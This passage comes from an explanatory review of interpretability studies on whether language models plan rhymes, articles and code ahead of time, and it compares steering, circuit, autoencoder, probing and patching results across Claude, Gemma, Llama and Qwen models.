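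Another example does involve a choice between actions. The prompt described a series of A/B choices, said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching. The lens showed mainly the strategy that suited the outcome, and swapping the strategies reversed the choice. This doesn't show that the model compares plans, since it could follow a rule such as "if sad, switch" without predicting what either option would lead to.

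### Words the lens adds and words it misses

A readout can include words that the model is not planning to use. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A line about a soldier marching at night could likewise bring up "fight" as a related idea rather than a chosen ending. The lens is also built to find words that the model might say later, so finding one is less surprising than it looks. Swapping the word for another addresses both problems by showing that the word affects what the model writes, but this evidence is limited by the number of couplets on which the swap has been tried.

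The lens can also miss planned words because it has vectors only for single tokens. A word that the tokenizer splits may appear as a fragment or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this with a template lens, which builds a vector for a whole word from the model's average activations just before that word is due. It handles words of up to four tokens about as well as single-token words, though it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

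Models use some information without putting it in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the counts did not move the break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. If rhyming were equally routine for a model, it could plan every line without the plans appearing in the lens readout.

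Failed swaps are similarly hard to interpret. In 192 trials that swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, the answer followed the swap 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, and number swaps worked in none. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word had barely registered in the readout, because the swap formula makes only a small change when both coordinates are small. Such a failure is better evidence about the vector than about whether the model represents the concept.

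Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, concludes that the J-space picks out something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis of such results. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to the introduction to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Golden makes a different objection in a comment on the review, that the lens finds a model's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. This seems right for the couplet, where the swap connects "light" to "morning" but doesn't show how the model chose "fight" or how a word at the end of a line influences the one before it.

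### Editing a plan in plain English

A different method, published two months earlier, returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding:

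$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the network that writes the description $z$ and AR the one that rebuilds the activation. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

For Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline after "grab it,", the method produced a description that mentioned rabbits and gave "habit" as another possible ending. It also included quotations that don't appear in the prompt. The team advises trusting recurring themes rather than details, and "rabbit" recurred throughout the description.

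Without intervention, Opus 4.6 wrote the same second line as Haiku, word for word. Anthropic published that line in 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have memorized it in training. A memorized ending could be present at the newline just as a planned one could. Using a new couplet would have avoided this ambiguity.

To test whether the representation affected the output, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference at the newline only. Once the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering succeeded only about half the time and that some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

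The result complements the fight couplet because it shows that a change at the newline alone can affect the end of the line. It is weaker evidence of backward planning. In the displayed example, "a starving rabbit" became "a ferocious mouse", but either adjective would suit either animal. Since the edited description mentioned mice repeatedly, the steering may also have made "mouse" more likely in general. The team acknowledges this and points to another experiment, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model choose odd numbers over even ones, although the edit named no number.

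Gurnee and colleagues later gave an automated investigator J-lens readouts from Opus 4.6 on the same couplet. The investigator judged four claims about the model's planning roughly as well as one using the autoencoder. However, the verdicts treated as correct came from the autoencoder study, and a comment by Viswanath quotes Nanda as not confident enough in autoencoders to trust them as ground truth. The two tools give consistent results about the rhyme, which is mildly reassuring because they work so differently, but neither tool's results verify the other's.

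Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a more direct intervention, replacing the whole newline activation with the one rebuilt from the mouse description rather than adding a difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently wrote "mouse" when they did this at the layer where the earlier study had located its plan, but Opus 4.6 did not change its behaviour. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6's plan may be most influential at another layer or spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation was too inaccurate. If the plan is spread over several tokens, the newline is less of a bottleneck in Opus 4.6 than it was in Haiku, and an experiment that intervenes only there could miss the plan.

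## Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

The Claude experiments covered only a few poems, and outsiders can't rerun them. Maar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for planning in 23 models whose weights anyone can download. The models come from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families and have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. When a model had both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, the researchers tested both.

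This project produced the report that criticized Anthropic's use of a single prompt. Its Manifund page lists the computing cost as $600 to $800. Training one cross-layer transcoder, even for a modest model, takes days on an expensive GPU.

### A vector from one rhyme to another

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in *-ing* or *-ight*, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, 1,050 in all. They used 85 lines per family to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they ran the model on the training lines of both, recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token near the end of each line, and subtracted one family's average from the other's:

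$$s_{A \to B} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p \in P_B} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{p \in P_A} x(p)\right), \qquad m = 1.5.$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two sets of training lines and $x(p)$ is the activation for line $p$. (The paper's printed formula omits the division, but its text describes averages.) Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual lines and keeps what differs between the families, which should mostly be the rhyme.

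With $m = 1$, adding the vector would move the average *-ing* line exactly onto the average *-ight* line. Suppose the two families average 2 and 6 along some direction. At $m = 1.5$ the vector adds 6, which takes a typical *-ing* line to 8, past the *-ight* average of 6. The researchers overshot on purpose because slightly larger multipliers gave more consistent effects.

They add the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line as usual. For each model and pair of families, they report results from the layer and position that worked best. Picking the best of many settings afterwards inflates the results, though probably not by much, since each rate comes from 1,000 sampled couplets.

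One example begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered from *-ing* to *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations first differ at "bathed", four words before "light". "Bathed in" suits "light" but would make no sense before "sing".

### Deleting the rhyme and asking for it back

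The rate at which steered lines end in the target rhyme family doesn't measure whether the earlier words in the line lead to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to check this. They take a second line that the model has written, delete its last word and the whole first line, and ask the same model to fill in the missing word. For instance, the model might see "And stood for years, enduring every" without the "brick" it originally had to rhyme with. If it still restores a word from the right family more often than chance, the middle of the line must have been leading to that family. Chance is the average rate at which the other rhyme families turn up.

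Every model beat chance. The words before the last one led to the new rhyme family in steered lines about as often as they led to the original family in unsteered lines, so steering generally changes those words as well as the last one.

The researchers also compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering at each token of the second line. In one Gemma3 27B couplet steered from *-ee* to *-ight*, the most likely token after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", so steering can change the model's prediction as early as the second word. This is weaker evidence of planning than regeneration, because a different word doesn't necessarily help to reach the rhyme.

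### Larger models, tuned models and the newline

Larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models. The planning measures mostly followed the same pattern. In most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without it. Steering succeeded much less often than that in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the worst at rhyming even without steering.

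Some of this trend comes from bigger models being better at rhyming, since the regeneration test can restore little when the original line never reached its rhyme. The point in the line where steering first made a difference varied much less with model size than the other measures did. Bigger models seem to use the rhyme more reliably, but not necessarily much earlier.

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) repeated the comparison with ten rhyme schemes and the same multiplier. Newline steering produced the target rhyme 85–95% of the time in Gemma3 27B but had no measurable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Their patching experiments showed the same pattern. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why a model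 uses the newline.

Maar and colleagues found a hint about the difference using a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, splits activations into features. One feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. Its activity on the first newline is evidently not just carried over from the preceding word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newlines.

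Even in the two Gemma models, the newline is not the only source of information about the rhyme. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when it could attend to either the last word or the newline, although its regeneration scores were highest with both. When the researchers blocked attention to both, it could no longer rhyme well.

In the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, they traced most of the newline's influence to two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they'd had under steering. They then compared the scores, before the softmax, of the first words of the two competing continuations. In the bird's wing couplet, "bathed" trailed "where" by 14.5 without steering and led by 3.39 with it. Replacing the two heads' outputs alone gave a lead of 2.06, so the fraction of the effect recovered was

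$$\frac{2.06 - (-14.5)}{3.39 - (-14.5)} \approx 93\%.$$

The figure ranged from 59% to 93% across four couplets. The sample is small, and the team had looked for points near the middle of the line where steering made a large difference. Still, the result identifies a route by which information about the rhyme reaches words well before the end of the line. The heads attend to the last word and newline of the first line from every position in the second, but they usually make a significant difference only towards the end of the second line.

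### "An eye" or "a heart"

Maar and colleagues tried the same method on questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They built steering vectors from questions that elicit each noun and applied them near the end of the question. In all 23 models, the balance between "a" and "an" moved towards the article that the new noun required. The target noun itself appeared much less often than when the question asked for it.

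As in the accountant example, this looks like planning one word ahead. However, the average activation before "an eye" may already include a component that makes "an" more likely. The vector could then change both the article and the noun without either change causing the other.

A small experiment on Gemma3 27B partly addresses this. The questions resembled "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". The model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On the keys question, steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed number.

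This shows that the vector carried information about the number, but not that the number determined the verb. The effect was also rare. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time, so the keys example accounts for nearly all of the change in the verb. Steering in the other direction never turned a "1" into a "3".

### Vectors of very different lengths

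Comparisons between models have a further problem, because the same multiplier can produce pushes of very different sizes. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) measured the length, or norm, of mean-difference vectors in three small models and found 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The longest vector is nearly thirty times the shortest, though Jacopin calls the variation tenfold, which is right only for the last two models. Steering halved the rhyme rate in Llama 3.2 3B, from 60% to 30%, but raised it in Gemma 2 2B, and the effects still went in opposite directions when Jacopin matched the size of the push.

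The raw lengths probably overstate the problem. A long vector does not push a model strongly if the model's activations are long too, and a mean difference always spans the gap between two rhyme families in that model's own units. It would be fairer to divide each vector's length by the typical length of an activation at the same layer. Without such a correction, Gemma's larger response to the same multiplier is not good evidence that it plans more than Llama.

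Jacopin's replication also tests the original result only loosely. Jacopin steered at a fixed depth, about 80% of the way through the network, while Maar and colleagues picked the best layer and found that last-word steering typically worked in early layers. At 80% depth, later positions may already have received the rhyme information from earlier layers.

Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), disagrees more directly about small models. It reported that mean-difference steering had an effect of less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups in Gemma 2 2B, and it concluded that only transcoder features could reveal planning. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note that cites Maar and colleagues and limits that conclusion to the six other methods tried.

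### A plan, or only the sound to rhyme with

Maar and colleagues conclude that internal planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The last-word results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the last word of the first line is also the cue for the rhyme. Any model that rhymes with "wing" must at some point use information about how "wing" sounds. If steering makes the stored representation of "wing" resemble that of an *-ight* word, the model will rhyme with *-ight* regardless of when it uses that representation. A model could therefore pass the steering test even if it wrote its line without preparing for the rhyme and used the representation only just before the final word.

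The paper's loose definition of forward planning doesn't exclude this case, because the sound of "wing" encodes a property of any word that will rhyme with it. Moving to the newline only partly solves the problem, since the newline could just hold a copy of the cue.

The regeneration test rules out the most extreme version of this story, in which the model ignores the rhyme until the last word. Such a model would not write lines that lead towards the rhyme, except when the theme happened to fit. But the test removes only one word, so a model could do well on it by using the cue shortly before the end to choose a stock phrase. One steered line in the study ended in "sun and rain", where "sun and" is probably enough to bring back "rain". The test therefore shows that the rhyme affected some earlier words, but not that the model had chosen an ending before it started the line.

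Theme is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation. First lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about darkness and brightness, and a second line on the same subject will suit another such word whether or not the model prepared a rhyme. Steered couplets reduce the problem because their first lines come from a different rhyme family, but a steering vector averaged over lines about night and light could still carry some of the theme. The researchers rebalanced the training lines where one ending dominated, which should have reduced this effect but not removed it.

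Some of the published samples look very much like improvisation. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B once wrote "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When steered towards *-ore* with a different kind of vector, made from a probe, it wrote "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The two lines are identical up to the last word, and "stick" makes no sense there. A few samples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can respond to steering and rhyme correctly without adapting the rest of the line.

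The experiment that best avoids the cue objection is in an appendix. The first line ended in "tight", and the researchers steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so changing the rhyme sound could not favour either one. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than it could for whole rhyme families. The vectors came from a few lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so theme may have contributed here too. There was also only one test line. Still, the result suggests that Gemma3 27B represents something about the particular word it will use. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

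Their data show that in all 23 models, the rhyme sound at the end of the first line influences the ending of the second line and at least some of the words before it. This doesn't establish that every model plans ahead, because the smallest ones could be looking back at the rhyme cue late in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of that kind in Qwen3, and in their stricter version of the regeneration test, the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

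## Circuit studies of grammar, couplets and code in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for forward and backward planning in five Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They started with sentences in which a model has to prepare for a word one token ahead. This is about the easiest task that involves backward planning, so a model that fails it is unlikely to plan a whole line of verse.

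### "An" before "accountant"

The sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is" needs "an" only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". They put one completed example before each description and recorded which word each model rated most likely.

Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", so they got none of the "an" cases right. The share of "an" cases that a model got right rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% at 14B.

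A second task used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer, 1, calls for "is". The 4B model chose "is" in slightly fewer than half the cases that needed it, and the 8B and 14B models chose it in all of them. The smaller models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers typed the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". Qwen3 14B and 32B tended to change the number to suit the verb instead.

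These results look less favourable to small models than those of Maar and colleagues, who could shift the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. Part of the difference is that shifting the balance is easier than making the correct word the model's first choice. The prompts may matter too. Maar and colleagues showed each model one answer with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen showed a single example picked at random, which would have had "a" about three times in four. That could have biased the smallest models towards "a".

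### Deleting and boosting the planned noun

To see how the models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs with transcoders that write only to their own layer. In Qwen3 14B, the prompt about financial records activated features for "accountant". These activated features that promote "a" or "an", which led the model to output "an". The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun directly or had the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

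They tested these features by changing their activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adding the resulting difference to the output of the MLP:

$$\Delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z).$$

On prompts that a model had answered correctly, they set the planning features to zero, which lowered the probability of "an". On prompts it had answered incorrectly, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly raised the probability of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default. They also did the same to randomly chosen active features as a control, and found that zeroing them occasionally did harm but multiplying them didn't help.

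The zeroing result is the more convincing of the two because removing the features' ordinary contribution was enough to produce a clear effect. The Haiku researchers often had to push features to negative values to get one, which left open how much the model normally relied on them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the vector for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an" simply because the two words often appear together. They changed the planning features while holding every other feature at its normal value, which left only the direct effect. The planning features' effects became much weaker, and boosting them now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as the ones that promote articles.

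One could also object that a model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the number is the result of a subtraction. That seems right, although in both tasks the model plans only one token beyond the next one.

The 4B and 8B models appear to have most of this circuit but use it unreliably. Many planning features were active when the models correctly chose "an", and far fewer were active when they didn't. Boosting the features helped, so the later part of the circuit must work at least sometimes.

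The method found much less evidence of planning in Spanish. On 411 nouns that take "el" or "la", no model's recall of "la" exceeded 60%, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. A small test in Chinese gave stronger results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one. The researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences and counted how often the measure word changed to match. The rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52%.

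### Looking back for the rhyme

For the couplets, Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, which made it unlikely that the models had memorised the second lines. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counts as a rhyme. The smaller models did worse. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit." The 4B model wrote "A love that grows beyond all doubt." Both lines start with "A love that grows," but only the 14B model's line rhymes, so that opening evidently doesn't require a planned rhyme.

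Hanna and Ameisen traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In one, Qwen3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models began the second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made attention heads read from the end of the first line. This brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

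The researchers tested the parts of the circuit separately. Boosting the features for an approaching line end made most models rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had originally rhymed every time, suppressing these features cut the rhyme rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The text stayed fluent, so the intervention hadn't just broken the models.

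With this circuit, a model can rhyme without holding a plan for the whole line. The circuit also fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models up to 32B rely on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line.

### Testing whether the line prepares for its rhyme

The rhyme features at the end of the first line could still be a plan if they also shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied a couplet's own rhyme features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a decent rate given that even the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen consider this forward planning.

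To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model supply the missing word while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to set up that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

The steering did change the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, it made the new line diverge from the original sooner than random sampling did. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. When the models continued the steered line without steering, they still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They did so almost 100% of the time when continuing the original line, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had kept only couplets that originally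 rhymed.

The main comparison also has a flaw. In their other couplet experiments, Hanna and Ameisen had the models take the most likely token at each step. If they did so here, a steered model that gets its own steered line back will write the same last word again. The score for steered lines is then the success rate of the steering, and it includes the lines where steering failed, which can't be expected to lead up to the new rhyme. This could hide a modest amount of backward planning. The results for the two largest models slightly favor such planning, so "hardly any" is a fairer reading than "none".

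### Why the regeneration test gives a different answer

Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models. Their regeneration test also deletes the last word of the second line, but it deletes the first line too. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement.

Steering Gemma2 9B towards *-ain* changed one line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". When the first line is removed, "sun and" still suggests "rain", while "enduring every" doesn't suggest any particular *-ain* word, so the steered line does well on the regeneration test.

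Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps the first line and the steering, so a model that has written "enduring every" can still use that context to produce an *-ain* word, "strain". The original line then scores as well as the steered one, even though only the steered line led up to the rhyme. The regeneration test therefore measures whether the words point to the rhyme by themselves, while Hanna and Ameisen's measures whether they help a model that can still get the rhyme from the context.

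The steering also differed in strength. Maar and colleagues' vectors produced the target rhyme about as often as most models rhymed normally. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and their steering worked less often, so there was less of an effect to detect.

The two findings are compatible if the rhyme influences a few words near the end of the line but the model could usually produce a rhyming line without that influence. Running both tests on the same Qwen3 couplets would show whether this is right.

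### Setting up "in the night"

Hanna and Ameisen did find some features in Qwen3 14B that would do this kind of local preparation. A few of its couplet graphs contained a feature that promoted one word, such as "night", and was active before the model wrote "in the night".

To see what such features do elsewhere, the researchers boosted them while models continued fragments of simple children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and led up to the word. The features were rare in the couplets, and the results depended on the strength of the boost.

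Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such a feature promotes stock phrases that end in its word. "Morning light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have arisen the same way. The carrot couplet in Haiku is harder to explain this way, because suppressing "rabbit" replaced a simile that began several words before the rhyme.

### Gemma improvises a couplet and plans some code

Nainani and colleagues had already given the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model released in 2024, in August 2025. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

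Their test has two parts. A candidate feature must first point towards a later token $y_m$, which means that $y_m$ is among the $K$ highest-scoring tokens when the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the feature's direction $d_f$ into scores:

$$y_m \in \mathrm{top}_K(W_U\, d_f).$$

The second part is their subtraction test, which requires $y_m$ to disappear and the words before it to change. Checking every feature at every position would take more than 40 million trials per prompt, so Nainani and colleagues kept only features that helped to produce the next token. They tested features with the same target together, in groups of about 50.

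No features in the couplet passed both parts. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word, so the team concluded that Gemma had improvised. The line's wording supports this, since "crunchy" describes a carrot much better than a habit.

The first part of the test could miss some plans, though, because a feature for a rhyme sound, or for a concept that works through other features, doesn't have to promote the final word directly. Jacopin makes the related point that searching for features by the words they promote tends to find ones that act just before the word appears.

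Jacopin's own experiments from September 2026 still suggest that Gemma 2 2B improvises its rhymes. Adding a feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't make the line rhyme with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's existing rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the whole newline activation with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that the newline doesn't hold the rhyme in this model, but it doesn't rule out a plan stored on the word before the newline.

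Nainani and colleagues found more planning in code. They took 60 short Python tasks from the MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) benchmark that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They could classify 24 of the solutions, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label, so the near-even split is weak evidence of how often the model plans when it writes code.

In one of the better examples, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It started with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits", and suppressing that feature made it write a program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests. The model had planned only a couple of tokens ahead, but the rest of the solution depended on that plan.

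Another example is much less convincing. The model had to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number and used the correct formula, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues report that it was planning the "2" in this formula as early as the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But a transformer can't use later tokens, and "nth tetrahedral number" comes after "find", so the feature can't have been planning this formula. Evidently, a feature can pass both parts of the test because the "2" it promotes happens to match a later token and subtracting the feature disrupts the program. Some of the 13 planning cases may therefore be false positives.

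The team also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were distributed randomly across the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But the planning tasks may just have been harder.

Nainani and colleagues found planning features in the base model too. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model answered correctly. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The Qwen3 results are more mixed, since the base models were slightly better at choosing "an" and the tuned models were much better at choosing "is".

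### Learning to plan one task at a time

Hanna and Ameisen attribute these uneven results to models learning to plan piecemeal. Training reduces a network's prediction error, or loss, and simple habits remove most of that error first. In their set of descriptions, always writing "a" rather than "an" is right 77% of the time. To get the rest right, a model has to work out the noun before writing the article and also learn how that noun affects the article. The second step is different for every task, because learning which nouns take "an" doesn't help a model lead up to a rhyme.

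On this account, a model learns to plan for a task only after it has made the easier improvements, and only if the task is common enough to be worth the capacity. Larger models have more capacity, so they plan in more situations. Hanna and Ameisen add that training may further reduce the benefit of planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even where the model would have chosen a wrong word.

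The account fits the results fairly well. Qwen3 14B handles "an" much better than "la", and it prepares for an article more reliably than for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. The account also fits the advantage of tuned Qwen3 models on "is", since that task needs arithmetic and instruction tuning includes a lot of arithmetic.

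But all of this evidence comes from fully trained models, and other explanations fit parts of it. The poor results in Spanish may only mean that Qwen3 isn't very good at Spanish, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge. A direct test would be to follow one model through training and check whether planning features for "an" appear only after the model has learned to write "a" by default. Researchers could also train small models on text with more or fewer "an" nouns and see whether the features appear earlier or later.

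## Probing and patching the end of the line

Circuit studies depend on transcoders, which exist for only a few open models. Probing and activation patching need little beyond the model itself, so researchers can apply them to many models and check every layer. Researchers ran probe studies first, looking for traces of later text in ordinary prose.

### What the early probes decoded

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single vector in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to lead to "New", and the team wanted to know whether it also contains "York".

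They tried two main approaches. One was to train a linear map from that vector to the later token. The other was to transplant the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J's remaining layers process it. The best version of the transplant replaced the prompt's words with ten trained vectors. It recovered the token after next in just over 48% of cases, compared with about a quarter for the linear map and 20.1% for a baseline using only token-pair frequencies. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer.

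The 48% accuracy overstates what the vector contains by itself, because when the transplanted run had to produce "York", its input already included "New". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy ranged from 26% where confidence was low to 95% where it was above 90%. Long names don't explain the result, since accuracy on them was slightly lower, at 44%. They didn't describe these results as planning.

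Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did. They trained probes on the vectors at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
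- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

The probes beat chance on all six in four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in their base versions. They still beat chance, though with lower accuracy, when trained on one dataset and tested on another. In further tests on length and animals, results improved with model size within each family, up to 72 billion parameters.

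Dong and colleagues count any successful probe of this kind as evidence of planning, which is too generous. A model doesn't plan to get a medical question wrong, so a probe that predicts its errors is probably detecting how hard the question is. Likewise, the number of steps in a solution depends on the problem, and the length of an answer depends on the kind of request. One could check this by training the same probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's answers nearly as well, the information would come from the prompt and not from a plan.

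The team also reports that probe accuracy starts high, dips in the middle of the response and recovers towards the end. They interpret this to mean that the model outlines its response, then focuses on the local text, then finishes according to the outline. But they reused probes trained on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may only mean that activations in the middle of the response look different from those.

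The animal is a better candidate for a plan because it is a specific word the model has not yet written. But the patching test by Hanna and Ameisen rarely produced the new animal, and it changed the animal at all in fewer than 30% of cases. Llama-3 8B, the only patched model that the earlier group had also used, responded more than the others, so there may be a weak effect in that model. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show whether these representations influence the text.

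### A handoff in one model out of fourteen

Ma and Rui combined probing with patching on couplets in six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma-3 and four of Llama-3, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They call a position planning-compatible if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. They set a harder test for a causally active planning site, where replacing the position's vector with one from a couplet that rhymes differently must substantially redirect the rhyme.

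Their probes are linear, predicting a word from an activation $h$ as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. As a control, they first trained probes on general text to predict the token eight steps ahead. These did no better than a baseline of token frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet a probe at the newline predicted it far better. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the need to rhyme greatly narrows the options. Anyone who knows that a line ends in "fright" can guess "night" with some success, whether or not the model has chosen it.

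Comparing the newline with the first token of the second line is more useful, since the model has read the whole first line by both points. In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage in accuracy grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The newline also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but in versions up to 8 billion parameters the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures come from whichever layer had the largest gap, so they are probably somewhat inflated.

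For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". While the model was continuing the "fright" line, they replaced the model's vector at one position with the one from the "fear" line. A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a change of theme can't easily explain the change of rhyme, as it might with steering vectors averaged from many lines about night and light.

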